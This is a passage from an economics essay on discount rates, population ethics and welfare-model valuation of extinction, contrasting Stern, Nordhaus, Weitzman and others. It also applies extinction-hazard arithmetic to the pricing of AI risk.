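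Weitzman also thought economists should distinguish their own preferences from other people's, and complained that Stern had made no serious effort to infer society's ρ from how people save and invest. It is fair to demand such an inference when a government acts for its citizens in decisions about their own lives, but less clearly fair when the harm falls on somebody born in 2150.

Markets don't supply a single rate either. Weitzman put the historical return on shares at about 7 per cent a year and on short-term US government debt at about 1 per cent. The higher rate suits a project that pays off most when the economy is doing well, and the lower rate suits one whose payoff is unrelated to the economy. DICE and most similar models make damage a fixed share of output, which implies the higher rate. Weitzman doubted that assumption, because warming does most harm to farms, coasts and wild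 places, whose fate may have little to do with progress in computing or medicine. If the payoff is half one kind and half the other, the right rate for a century is 1.7 per cent, so an analyst who follows Nordhaus in using market rates can still arrive at a rate close to Stern's.

Nordhaus also tried to show that Stern's values lead to absurd advice. He imagined scientists discovering a "wrinkle" in the climate that would reduce consumption by 0.1 per cent forever, starting in 2200. By Stern's method, the world should give up as much as 56 per cent of one year's consumption, or about $30 trillion, to remove it. Average consumption would fall for one year from $10,000 to $4,400 to prevent a drop from $130,000 to $129,870 from 2200 onwards.

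When η is 1, losing 0.1 per cent of consumption lowers a person's wellbeing by 0.001 units, however rich they are. With ρ at 0.1 per cent, a loss that recurs every year forever counts 1,000 times as much as a single year's loss, or 1 unit. Discounting this for the 195 years before the loss begins leaves 0.82 units, the same as the loss from giving up 56 per cent of consumption for one year.

The example is effective, but Nordhaus's values fail a similar test. With ρ at 1.5 per cent, η at 2 and growth at 2 per cent, they imply that the world should pay at most 0.003 per cent of a year's consumption, or about $1.7 billion, to remove the wrinkle. By 2200 the wrinkle would cost more than $2.5 trillion a year. Most people would find it strange to refuse to pay $2 billion once to prevent that loss for ever.

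### Dasgupta's objection to η

Dasgupta agreed with Stern that ρ should be about 0.1 per cent but disagreed with him about η. He thought that setting η at 1 meant caring little about how wellbeing is distributed, and implied that people today should make large sacrifices for descendants who will be much better off. Nordhaus's wrinkle example supports him. If Stern had kept ρ at 0.1 per cent and raised η to 2, the justified payment to remove the wrinkle would have fallen from 56 per cent of a year's consumption to about half of 1 per cent.

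His own illustration was about saving. In a simple economy where investment earns $r$ and growth comes only from saving, the best share of income to save is

$$s = \frac{r-\rho}{\eta r}$$

If the return on saving is 4 per cent, Stern's values imply that people should save 97.5 per cent of their income. Dasgupta called this rate "patently absurd". Britain was saving about 15 per cent at the time. Raising η to 2 lowers the implied rate to 49 per cent.

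The result depends on the example's unusual assumption that nobody gets richer unless somebody saves. In DICE, better technology also raises incomes, and capital contributes only 30 per cent of output. Even at Stern's values, saving in such an economy settles below 30 per cent of output in the long run. So the example shows that Stern's values are demanding, but 97.5 per cent is far more than they would require a real country to save.

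Dasgupta pointed out that a higher η can justify spending more on climate change, because it also makes a planner more averse to risk. Suppose consumption in a century will certainly be four times today's. An extra dollar then is worth 25 cents of today's money if η is 1, and 6 cents if it is 2 (leaving ρ aside). Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that consumption halves instead. The dollar is worth 43 cents if η is 1, 46 cents if it is 2 and 81 cents if it is 3, because a higher η gives more weight to the case where consumption halves. Dasgupta criticised Stern for not reporting how his results changed with η.

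Weitzman found an inconsistency in Stern's choice as well. Climate change hurts poor countries most, but this is a reason for urgent action only if a dollar matters much more to the poor, which requires a high η. The case for asking the present generation to pay on behalf of descendants who may be ten times as rich is stronger with a low η, so Stern cannot make both arguments at full strength with the same value.

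### Weitzman's middle position

Weitzman agreed with Nordhaus that Stern's inputs were extreme, but thought Stern's conclusion might be right for the wrong reasons. In one argument, he showed that an analyst who doesn't know which discount rate is correct should average the present values the rates produce, rather than the rates themselves. For Stern's and Nordhaus's rates, the present values of $249,000 and $4,700 average about $127,000, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.1 per cent, whereas averaging the rates gives 3.45 per cent. (Weitzman's own example used rates of 1.4 and 6 per cent and gave 2 per cent.) Over longer periods the combined rate falls further towards the lower one, because the present value at the higher rate becomes too small to add much to the average.

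Assigning probabilities to the two positions treats a disagreement about values as if it were uncertainty about a fact. Someone who thinks it is wrong to discount people's welfare just because they live later will not accept a 50 per cent chance that doing so is right, and neither will someone who thinks governments must follow market rates. The method is more convincing for the parts of the rate that depend on uncertain facts, such as growth over the next century.

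Weitzman also argued that Stern's urgency came from fear of a climate catastrophe, which Stern's formal model could not express, and that a low discount rate brought this fear into the analysis indirectly. He wanted economists to treat climate policy as insurance against disaster and to analyse small chances of enormous losses explicitly. In the meantime he suggested a rate between 2 and 4 per cent, with emission cuts that increase steadily over ten or twenty years while scientists look for early signs of runaway warming.

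### Philosophical defences of discounting wellbeing

Most philosophers who have written on the subject reject discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, object that Stern ignored an ethical tradition, going back to David Hume, that permits people to care more about those closer to them. They think most of the world's public also sees its duties to later generations this way. This view could justify counting grandchildren for more than strangers, but it is a poor fit for a constant yearly rate. At 1.5 per cent, somebody alive in 2200 counts for more than four times as much as somebody alive in 2300, although both are equally strangers to anyone living now.

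Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, gives a different defence. He thinks a rate of zero asks too much, because future people may be so numerous that tiny benefits to them would outweigh large losses to everyone alive. He also rejects high rates, which make even near-certain long-term benefits count for almost nothing. His solution is to discount for the chance that a policy will turn out to make no difference. An analyst may do this for an event that meets two conditions:

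- the chance of the event does not depend on anything in the model, including the policies under comparison;
- once the event has happened, it no longer matters which policy people chose.

When the policy is a carbon tax, an asteroid that kills everyone meets both conditions. The tax does not change the chance of the impact, and after the impact it makes no difference whether there was a tax. The analyst can therefore leave the asteroid out of the model and multiply each future year's benefits by the chance that it has not yet struck.

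Mintz-Woo finds three such events for climate policy. He takes Stern's 0.1 per cent a year for extinction from causes other than climate, then adds 0.01 per cent for people leaving Earth and the same for people living on Earth but protected from the climate, for instance under domes. The total is 0.12 per cent a year. He admits that the figures are tentative. He also mistakenly pairs a 50 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 with a rate of 0.42 per cent a year, when such a chance, counted from 2019, would require about 0.85 per cent.

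Derek Parfit objected in 1984 that a discount rate of this kind misstates our moral view, because distant harms are less likely but no less important. Mintz-Woo answers that the rate gives the present value of a future benefit and does not lower its value to the person who receives it. Broome would prefer analysts to list every scenario with its own probability and value. Mintz-Woo accepts that both methods rank policies the same way, but says his is easier because the analyst never has to decide how bad extinction is. If extinction is equally likely and equally bad under both policies, its value does not affect the comparison.

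### Where expert opinion lies now

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked more than 200 experts for their preferred long-term rate and for each of its components. The median long-term rate was 2 per cent, and more than three-quarters of the experts found it acceptable. Their 2015 working paper gives a mean of 2.27 per cent, with answers from 0 to 10 per cent. It also reports that over 90 per cent of respondents could accept a rate between 1 and 3 per cent. The most common answer for ρ was zero, and the median was 0.5 per cent.

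Within the agreed range of 1 to 3 per cent, the choice of rate still changes the present value of damage in a century by a factor of about seven. The $1 million of damage is worth $370,000 at 1 per cent and $52,000 at 3 per cent. Most of the experts did not get their rate by applying the simple Ramsey rule to their own components. They wanted official guidance to account for uncertainty, the growing scarcity of nature relative to other goods, and other ethical approaches.

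Nesje, Freeman and colleagues extended the survey to philosophers. They found that philosophers and economists could agree on climate policy for different reasons, although philosophers might have been expected to side with Stern against the economists. They argue that including more disciplines can produce "multidisciplinary support for climate action".

Opinion has therefore settled near 2 per cent, the central rate in GIVE and in EPA's 2023 report. At that rate the $1 million is worth $138,000, more than half of Stern's figure and 29 times Nordhaus's. This only partly favours Stern, because the survey respondents gave a rate for safe payoffs, while Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent includes a reward for risk. The discount rate in DICE-2023 also still starts well above 2 per cent.

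### Extinction hazard inside the discount rate

A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction adds up to 9.5 per cent over a century. Stern took this hazard as given, which is reasonable for a study of climate policy if most of the danger comes from elsewhere. An analyst of AI can't do the same, because changing the hazard is one of the main purposes of AI policy.

The smaller the hazard, the more future wellbeing the planner can expect. Suppose wellbeing is the same every year for as long as humanity lasts, and the planner has no other reason to discount. If the hazard is $h$ a year, the expected total is $1/h$ years' worth of wellbeing, or 1,000 years' worth at Stern's 0.1 per cent.

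The middle row of the table adds a hazard of about 0.04 per cent a year, based on the 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 that the AI experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The last row adds 1 per cent a year, roughly the rate implied by Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within ten years. Both rows assume that the added hazard continues for ever.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of extinction in a century | Expected future, in years of wellbeing | Cost of a one-off extra 1% risk today |
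|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 9.5% | 1,000 | 10 years |
| 0.14% (plus AI experts) | 13% | 714 | 7 years |
| 1.1% (plus 1% a year) | 67% | 91 | 0.9 years |

A training run that adds a 1 per cent risk of extinction does 11 times as much expected harm in the safest of these worlds as in the most dangerous. People who believe that humanity will always face a high annual risk should therefore put a lower price on each additional bit of risk, because there is less future to lose. They should also put a very high value on permanently reducing the annual risk, since a fall from 1.1 to 0.1 per cent adds 909 years of wellbeing.

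The value of the future then depends on how long the danger lasts. If the hazard is 1.1 per cent for only ten years and 0.1 per cent afterwards, the expected future is worth about 905 years, almost as much as in the safe world. An analyst pricing AI risk in 2026 would have to forecast the hazard in 2100 and 2500, and that forecast would affect the price more than this year's hazard would.

Stern's disagreement with Nordhaus also matters here. If a planner adds 1.5 per cent of pure impatience to the hazard, the expected future is worth about 63 years at a hazard of 0.1 per cent and 38 years at 1.1 per cent. Removing the extra danger then raises the future's value by about 60 per cent, whereas for Stern, who adds no pure impatience, the value rises elevenfold.

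Mintz-Woo's conditions explain why the analyst cannot leave the hazard in the discount rate. A rule on AI safety changes the chance of extinction, so it fails the first condition, and extinction no longer cancels out when the analyst compares outcomes with and without the rule. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year with the rule and 0.2 per cent without it. The expected future is then 1,000 years with the rule and 500 without it. Discounting both at a fixed 0.1 per cent would give 1,000 years for each, and the rule would appear to have no value. The analyst has to calculate the chance of survival separately for each policy, as Andrew Leigh's term $S_t$ allows, and then judge how good or bad extinction is, which Mintz-Woo's method was designed to avoid. An analyst who uses a survival term must also remove the 0.1 per cent from ρ to avoid counting the same danger twice.

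Leaving the hazard in the discount rate can reverse the advice. If AI raises the hazard from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, the cost of the toy tonne of carbon falls from $350 to $32, with Stern's other values unchanged. That is correct for carbon, because future people are less likely to exist and suffer from the warming. But an analyst who used the same higher rate to price AI risk would conclude that AI's long-term harm matters less as AI becomes more dangerous.

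### Why growth does not make extinction matter less

The growth term in the Ramsey rule discounts small losses to future people because they will be richer. This reasoning does not apply to extinction, which would take away their entire lives, because a richer life does not contain less wellbeing than a poorer one.

Suppose a person today consumes $10,000 a year and, after a century of 2 per cent annual growth, a later person consumes $72,400. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth about a seventh as much to the later person. To compare whole lives, an analyst also has to choose the consumption at which a life is neither better nor worse than no life. If that is $1,000 a year, for illustration, a year of the later life contains 86 per cent more wellbeing than a year of today's. If η is 2, it contains about 10 per cent more. Either way, the later person's death is the larger loss, before any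 discount for time.

An analyst working in dollars gets the same result, because the VSL rises with income, and with η at 1 or 2 that rise more than offsets the growth term. It is a mistake to value a future death at today's VSL and then discount it at the full rate. At Nordhaus's full rate of 5.5 per cent, one life today would outweigh 211 lives a century from now. If the analyst discounts wellbeing at Nordhaus's ρ alone, 1.5 per cent, one life today outweighs 4.4 equally good lives. At Stern's ρ of 0.1 per cent, it outweighs 1.1.

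Faster growth from AI would reduce the present value of ordinary future damage, but it would not make extinction less important. If incomes grew by 5 per cent a year, $1 million of ordinary damage a century from now would be worth $6,900 today at Stern's ρ and η, and $19 at Nordhaus's.

The growth rate in the formula must also be that of the people who bear the loss. If AI makes the average person much richer but leaves some workers' descendants no better off than their ancestors, the growth term for those descendants is zero. The same $1 million of damage to them would be worth $905,000 today at Stern's ρ, or $226,000 at Nordhaus's.

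## How a welfare model values extinction

Standard climate models cannot represent extinction. *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) points out that the leading models take population from an outside forecast, so climate change cannot alter the number of people. If an analyst sets the damage from warming in DICE to 99 per cent of output, the damage kills no one in the model. The population stays in the billions, and someone who used to consume $20,000 a year now consumes about $200.

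In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) calls it "manifestly absurd" to let consumption fall to zero while population stays the same. This assumption also distorts the calculation, because in many welfare formulas wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. This is how Weitzman's "dismal theorem" produces an unlimited willingness to pay for safety. A modeller who wants to include extinction has to let population fall to zero and decide how an empty world compares with an inhabited one.

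### The problem of the zero point

The Ramsey rule uses only the value of an extra dollar, $c^{-\eta}$. The formula for wellbeing that goes with it is

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

With η = 2, the formula for wellbeing becomes −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year has a wellbeing of −0.00005, and a billionaire's is slightly below zero. If the modeller gives an empty world a value of zero, each additional person lowers the total, and a planner who maximised total wellbeing would choose extinction over any population, however rich.

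Economists don't intend this result; they use the formula to compare more consumption with less, and only differences in wellbeing matter for that comparison. Other values of η have a similar problem. With η = 1, wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, so a person living on $900 has a positive score if the modeller measures consumption in dollars and a negative one if in thousands of dollars. With η below 1, every life scores above zero, even that of a person who is starving.

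The repair is to add a constant. With η = 2 the formula becomes

$$u(c) = \frac{1}{c_0} - \frac{1}{c}$$

which is zero when $c$ equals $c_0$. Choosing the constant is called utility normalisation, and $c_0$ is the neutral consumption level, at which the model counts a life as neither better nor worse than no life. The choice has moral content. The international line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year, and hundreds of millions of people live below it. An analyst who sets $c_0$ at $1,000 is treating many of their lives as worse than nothing, which few of them would accept.

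The constant also determines how survival in poverty compares with extinction. Suppose AI left people alive but living on $800 a year. With $c_0$ at $500, that future would be better than extinction, and with $c_0$ at $1,000 it would be worse.

### The value of a year of life

To express a year of life in money, divide the wellbeing it contains by the wellbeing from one more dollar, which is $1/c^2$ when η is 2:

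$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)} = \frac{1/c_0 - 1/c}{1/c^2} = \frac{c^2}{c_0} - c$$

Dividing by $c$ gives the same value in years of consumption:

$$\frac{c}{c_0} - 1$$

The table shows this calculation for someone who consumes $20,000 a year. The last column uses η = 1, for which the formula is the natural logarithm of $c/c_0$.

| Neutral level, $c_0$ | Value in years of consumption, η = 2 | Value in dollars, η = 2 | Value in years of consumption, η = 1 |
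|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 39 | $780,000 | 3.7 |
| $1,000 | 19 | $380,000 | 3.0 |
| $2,000 | 9 | $180,000 | 2.3 |

The values are much higher when η is 2 because an extra dollar is then worth only 1/400 as much to someone on $20,000 as to someone on $1,000. It therefore takes many more of the richer person's dollars to match a year of life. Without the constant, the η = 2 formula gives −1, so the model would count each lost year of life as a gain worth a year's consumption.

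### Setting the neutral level from the VSL

Analysts can try to infer $c_0$ from what people pay for safety. In the earlier example, the VSL makes each remaining year worth $250,000. If the person consumes $50,000 a year, a year of life is worth five years of consumption. With η = 2, $c/c_0 - 1 = 5$, so $c_0$ is $50,000 divided by 6, or about $8,300. More than half the world's people consume less than that. With η = 1, $\ln(c/c_0) = 5$, so $c_0$ is about $340.

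The same VSL is therefore consistent with neutral levels that differ by a factor of 25. Evidence on how the VSL changes with income helps a little in choosing between them. In this example, the η = 2 formula implies that the VSL rises by 2.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income, and the η = 1 formula implies 1.2 per cent. An elasticity of 2.2 is above every value that EPA has considered, so an analyst who uses η = 2 for discounting should be wary of using it to derive $c_0$ from a VSL.

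A deeper difficulty is that the VSL leaves out people who would never be born. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) notes that the value of avoiding extinction looks like a VSL mathematically but concerns adding people to a population, not extending existing lives. Someone could reasonably pay a lot to avoid dying and still see no loss if a stranger is never conceived. Using the VSL is safer for disasters that kill some of the people now alive. Méjean and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck that uses it to convert deaths in events such as the 1918 flu pandemic into an equivalent fall in consumption.

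### Why an SCC does not need the constant

An ordinary SCC compares two runs of a model with the same people in both. Suppose an extra tonne lowers someone's consumption from $20,000 to $19,999. The lost wellbeing is 1/19,999 − 1/20,000, and the term $1/c_0$ has dropped out because it appears in both runs. A modeller can publish an SCC without ever saying which lives are worth living. (Deaths bring the constant back if the modeller values them through the welfare formula, as Bressler does. EPA avoids this by attaching a VSL to each death.)

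Once an activity can change how many people live, the constant in the utility function no longer cancels. Suppose that population and consumption of $20,000 per person stay the same for ever, and that the extinction hazard is Stern's 0.1 per cent a year, which gives an expected future of 1,000 years. With η = 2 and $c_0$ at $1,000, extinction costs 19 years of the world's consumption for each expected year lost, or 19,000 years in total. An activity that adds a one-in-a-million risk of extinction therefore does expected harm equal to 1.9 per cent of one year's world consumption. The harm is 3.9 per cent with $c_0$ at $500 and 0.9 per cent with $c_0$ at $2,000. With no constant it is −0.1 per cent, so a Pigouvian tax would subsidise activities that raise the risk of extinction.

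*Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2014; published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* in 2015) shows how much the zero point can matter. It uses a small growth model in which carbon dioxide raises the yearly chance of a collapse. Nothing people do before the collapse affects life after it. Wellbeing is zero at the survivors' consumption level, so that level is the model's $c_0$. It is $1,000 a year in the main runs, about 85 per cent below the starting level of $6,500. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber also tried $10, which they say could represent extinction.

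Lowering the consumption level at which life has zero value from $1,000 to $10 changed the best long-run policy about as much as making the collapse risk from carbon dioxide 100 times higher. This is because the lower level raises the value of a life-year by a similar factor. At η = 2, close to the model's 2.1, a year of life for someone who consumes $6,500 a year is worth 5.5 years of consumption with the $1,000 level and 649 with the $10 level, a ratio of 118.

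Bommier and colleagues mainly studied the planner's attitude to the risk itself. Leaving time preference aside, a standard planner is indifferent between 1,000 more good years for certain and a coin toss between none and 2,000. They compared this planner with one who dislikes the gamble, adjusting the two so that both would accept the same interest rate in a world without climate risk. At the lower of two assumed risks, the standard planner, with a pure rate of time preference of 1.5 per cent, barely changed its policy, while the cautious planner kept carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level. Replacing the standard planner with the cautious one had about the same effect as increasing the risk 100-fold.

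Most of that gap disappeared when Bommier and colleagues lowered the standard planner's rate of time preference to 0.1 per cent. The standard planner then chose almost the same strict policy as the cautious one. So the gap is partly another effect of discounting future wellbeing, which the cautious planner does not do.

### Total and average views

The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing. The best argument for it is that whether a new life is good should not depend on people the decision doesn't affect, such as those who died centuries ago. The best-known objection is that it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It implies that 2 trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, would be a better outcome than 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, because the total would be 2 trillion instead of 1 trillion.

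The average view avoids this by counting how well people live, not how many there are. But Millner explains that it also has an odd consequence. If everyone has a wellbeing of −10, adding people at −5 raises the average, so creating more lives not worth living would count as an improvement.

Scovronick and colleagues tested both views in the 2013 version of DICE, using the United Nations' high and low population forecasts. On the total view, the best carbon price in 2025 was 85 per cent higher with the high forecast than with the low one, because the same warming would hurt more people. On the average view it was only 5 per cent higher. On the total view, switching from the low forecast to the high one raised the price about as much as lowering the pure rate of time preference from Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent to Stern's 0.1 per cent.

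None of those percentages depends on $c_0$, because each carbon price is calculated from a single population forecast. The team then compared the forecasts. On the total view, the high-population future was worth 192 per cent of the middle one and the low-population future 40 per cent. On the average view, the figures were 99.5 and 100.6 per cent. The number of people differs between these futures, so the 192 and 40 per cent figures would change if DICE used a different zero point.

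Méjean and colleagues treat population ethics as an adjustable parameter, β. They multiply the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives by $N^{\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of those people. Doubling $N$ doubles the value of the outcome if β is 1 (the total view), raises it by 41 per cent if β is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged if β is 0 (the average view). In their climate model, the extinction hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, plus an extra amount for each degree of warming above 1 °C. The model does not otherwise discount wellbeing. They compare taking no climate action, limiting warming to 3 °C and limiting it to 2 °C. The table gives results for η = 1.5, with ordinary climate damage included.

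| Extra yearly extinction risk per degree | Best policy on the average view (β = 0) | Best policy on the total view (β = 1) | Smallest β tested at which 2 °C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 °C | 3 °C | Never |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 °C | 2 °C | 0.9 |
| 1 in a million | 3 °C | 2 °C | 0.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 or more | 2 °C | 2 °C | 0 |

The disagreement about population therefore matters only when the added risk is tiny. At 1 in 100,000 per degree, a century at 2 °C adds about 0.1 per cent to the chance of extinction, which is enough for both views to favour the strictest policy. With η at 2.5, they agree once the added risk reaches 1 in 10,000.

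The average view supports strict policy here because later generations in the model are richer. If one generation has a wellbeing of 10 and the next would have 20, extinction after the first lowers the average from 15 to 10. If the next would have only 5, extinction raises the average from 7.5 to 10. The agreement in the table therefore depends on a forecast of growth.

It also depends on averaging over everyone who ever lives. Scovronick and colleagues instead average welfare within each year and add up the yearly averages. If an analyst extends their method to extinction by assigning zero to years with no people, every lost year lowers the sum, as it does on the total view. So "average utilitarianism" can imply that extinction is almost no loss or an almost total one, depending on which formula the model uses.

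The time horizon can also reverse the answer. Méjean and colleagues had to run their model for 10,000 years, because a shorter run leaves out later generations and can make doing nothing wrongly appear better. GIVE stops in 2300, which is late enough for an SCC at ordinary discount rates but could be too early for valuing extinction.

A higher η lowers both the loss from reducing present consumption and the gain from making extinction less likely, according to the published version, *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020). These changes have opposite effects on the case for strict climate policy. The paper found that a low η usually favours strict policy, with some exceptions. In the life-year table, going from η = 1 to η = 2 raises the value of a year, because the welfare value of the dollars given up falls faster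 than that of the life.

### Critical-level views

Some philosophers and economists, including Broome, hold that adding a person improves the world only if that person's wellbeing exceeds a critical level, α. The value of an outcome is then

$$N(\bar{U} - \alpha)$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $\bar{U}$ is their average wellbeing. The best argument for this view is that it avoids the repugnant conclusion, since lives below α subtract from the total, while keeping the total view's independence from people whom the decision does not affect. The price is that a huge population of people whose lives are slightly good for them can rank below a small population whose lives are bad. Millner thinks this is an acceptable compromise.

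In a model, a critical level works like a higher $c_0$. Suppose people find life worth living above $1,000 a year, but the analyst thinks new lives improve the world only above $2,000. The value of a future life-year in the earlier example then falls from 19 years of consumption to 9.

Millner also shows that letting population fall with consumption makes catastrophe less dominant than in Weitzman's analysis. Suppose η is 2 and consumption drops to a hundredth of its former level. In the uncorrected formula, each survivor's score is 100 times as negative. If only one person in 10,000 survives, the total is a hundredth as negative as before. As population approaches zero, the value of the outcome approaches zero instead of minus infinity, so the loss from extinction is the value of the good lives that would have followed, which is large but finite. With this formula, the loss is finite only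 if population falls fast enough, which Millner thinks very likely. Only a formula in which wellbeing has a lower limit guarantees a finite loss.

### When only existing people count

A person-affecting view rests on the idea that there is no loss unless somebody suffers it. A strict version counts only people who are alive now, all of whom would still lose the rest of their lives in an extinction. If that is 40 years each, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction costs 0.076 per cent of a year's consumption in the earlier example, a twenty-fifth of the figure on the total view.

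| View | Harm from a one-in-a-million extinction risk, as a share of one year's world consumption |
|---|---|
| Total | 1.9% |
| Average for each year, added up | 1.9% |
| Critical level at $2,000 | 0.9% |
| Only existing people | 0.076% |
| Average over everyone who ever lives | About 0, unless later people are better off |

All five rows assume η = 2, constant population and consumption, and a neutral level of $1,000 for the person living the life. An analyst can also give future generations a partial weight, as Charles Jones does, which falls between the total view and the strict one.

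The strict view is hard to combine with climate economics because it would remove from the SCC all harm to people not yet born, who suffer most of the damage. A milder version counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose, but this excludes almost everyone alive after a few generations, because a large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. Someone who supports a carbon price for the sake of people in 2150 therefore cannot dismiss extinction just by saying that future people don't exist yet. They would have to hold that it matters how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but not whether there are any.

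### Results that hold on every view

The SCC for a given population does not depend on the neutral level on any of these views. Comparing two ways of reducing the same extinction risk at the same date does not require settling population ethics either. If one safety measure removes twice as much risk per dollar as another, it is the better buy whether a life-year is worth 39 years of consumption or 9, and whether the future counts in full or not at all. This holds only if extinction is a loss, which on most of these views requires that the lives it would remove are above the neutral or critical level. On the view that takes the average over everyone who ever lives, it requires that later lives would be better than the average so far.

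How much spending is justified does depend on the view. An agency could rank AI safety measures by risk removed per dollar without choosing $c_0$, but it would need $c_0$ to decide where on the list to stop.

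## Why a price per unit fails for large and irreversible losses

Multiplying a price by a quantity measures a loss only when the loss is too small to change how much people value each unit. Economists call larger changes non-marginal. One more tonne of carbon dioxide is easily small enough, but a century of the world's emissions and human extinction are both non-marginal.

In the toy model of a tonne, annual damage at 1.5 °C of warming rises at a rate of $779 billion per degree. Multiplying that rate by the 1.5 degrees so far gives $1,168 billion, twice the model's actual damage of $584 billion, because earlier warming did less harm per degree. Applying the same rate to the next 1.5 degrees also gives $1,168 billion, but the model's damage would rise by $1,752 billion. An analyst who knows the whole damage curve can avoid these errors by adding up the damage along it.

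### Large projects

A second error remains even when the analyst has the damage in dollars right. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, examine what happens when a project is big enough to make people noticeably richer or poorer. Standard cost-benefit analysis values every dollar gained or lost in a given year at the same rate, which is accurate only if

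$$u(c+\Delta) \approx u(c) + u'(c)\,\Delta$$

Here $c$ is consumption without the project, $\Delta$ is the change the project makes to it, and $u'(c)$ is the wellbeing from one more dollar before the change. A large loss breaks the condition because each lost dollar reduces wellbeing by more as people become poorer. The table compares the two sides for η = 1, where wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption.

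| Share of consumption lost | Loss of wellbeing at a fixed price | Actual loss of wellbeing | Share of the loss counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 72% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2.30 | 39% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.61 | 21% |

Dietz and Hepburn tested the method in DICE on a plan to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million, one and a half times its pre-industrial level, over the two centuries from 2005. They compared total welfare with and without the plan, then valued the plan in the standard way, using discount rates fixed in advance from a growth forecast. With η at 0.5 and a pure rate of time preference of 1 per cent, the standard method was off by $25 trillion, about 30 per cent of the plan's true value. With η at 1, the plan raised welfare, but the standard method gave it a negative value under two of the three growth forecasts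 they tried.

The standard method undervalued this plan, partly because it converted future gains into today's money. Each extra dollar adds less wellbeing than the last, so only a disproportionately large sum today can match a very large future gain.

Projects much smaller than a global climate plan can also fail the test. The Nam Theun II dam in Laos cost up to $240 million a year to build, in a country that was consuming about $2.5 billion a year. For some values of η between 3 and 3.75, the standard method got the sign of the dam's value wrong. Dietz and Hepburn propose comparing total welfare in two runs of a model instead. For extinction, that comparison requires a value for an empty world, which depends on the zero point of the wellbeing scale.

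### The dismal theorem

Comparing total welfare does not help if the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* how quite ordinary assumptions can produce an infinite expected loss, a result he called the dismal theorem.

He asked how much consumption people should give up today to add one certain unit of consumption in the distant future. If $C$ is future consumption as a multiple of today's, the answer is

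$$E[M] = \beta\,E\left[C^{-\eta}\right]$$

where β allows for impatience and $E$ is an average over possible futures. The term $C^{-\eta}$ is the value of an extra unit. With η at 2, it is 4 if consumption halves and 10,000 if consumption falls to a hundredth of today's level. The average therefore depends on how quickly the probability of a collapse shrinks as the collapse gets worse.

If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width, the probability of extreme outcomes falls so fast that the average is finite, and the usual discounting formulas follow from it.

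But people can only estimate the width from a limited number of observations, which Weitzman compared to the findings of scientific studies. They must allow for the true curve being wider than their data suggest. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly than it would if the width were known. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.

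The value of an extra unit then grows faster than the probability shrinks. For example, with η at 2 and a fairly thin version of the fat tail, doubling the size of a collapse (on the logarithmic scale) makes it 1,024 times less likely, but going from size 10 to size 20 multiplies the value of an extra unit by 485 million. The larger collapse therefore adds far more to the average than the smaller one, the next doubling adds more still, and the sum has no limit. On a bell curve with a width of 1, the probability would fall by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ between size 10 and size 20, and the sum would be finite.

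In a collapse of size 10, somebody who now consumes $20,000 a year would have 91 cents a year. Nobody could live on that, so the infinity comes from states of the world in which there would be no consumers. Weitzman therefore set a floor under consumption, the level at which people die. With η at 2, the floor as a share of today's consumption is

$$D = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

where λ is the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of its own end. For one person, λ is the VSL divided by yearly consumption, and Weitzman put it at roughly 100. For civilisation or all life on Earth he thought it should be much higher, but he had no way to measure it.

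The floor makes the answer finite but dependent on λ. A one-in-10,000 chance of ending up at the floor alone adds about 1 unit to what people should give up today if λ is 100, and about 100 units if λ is 1,000. Formally, the theorem is that the answer rises without limit as λ rises, however much data people have.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers that might be comparable to climate change in the worst case. He thought none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, but admitted that this was perhaps little more than raw intuition. His argument about other risks depended on how much people know about them. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from past collisions. Natural selection has already tried countless mutations, which gives some reason to doubt that a gene engineered into a crop would take over in the wild. Advanced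 AI has no comparable record of past events or natural trials, so by Weitzman's test it belongs with the risks people know least about.

### What the replies leave standing

Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. He accepted that economists cannot apply cost-benefit analysis where those conditions hold. In an earlier paper, he objected that the underlying formula implies that society would pay any sum to remove a vanishingly small chance of zero consumption, for instance from a killer asteroid. People don't behave like this, and a society that tried to would run out of money dealing with the first such danger.

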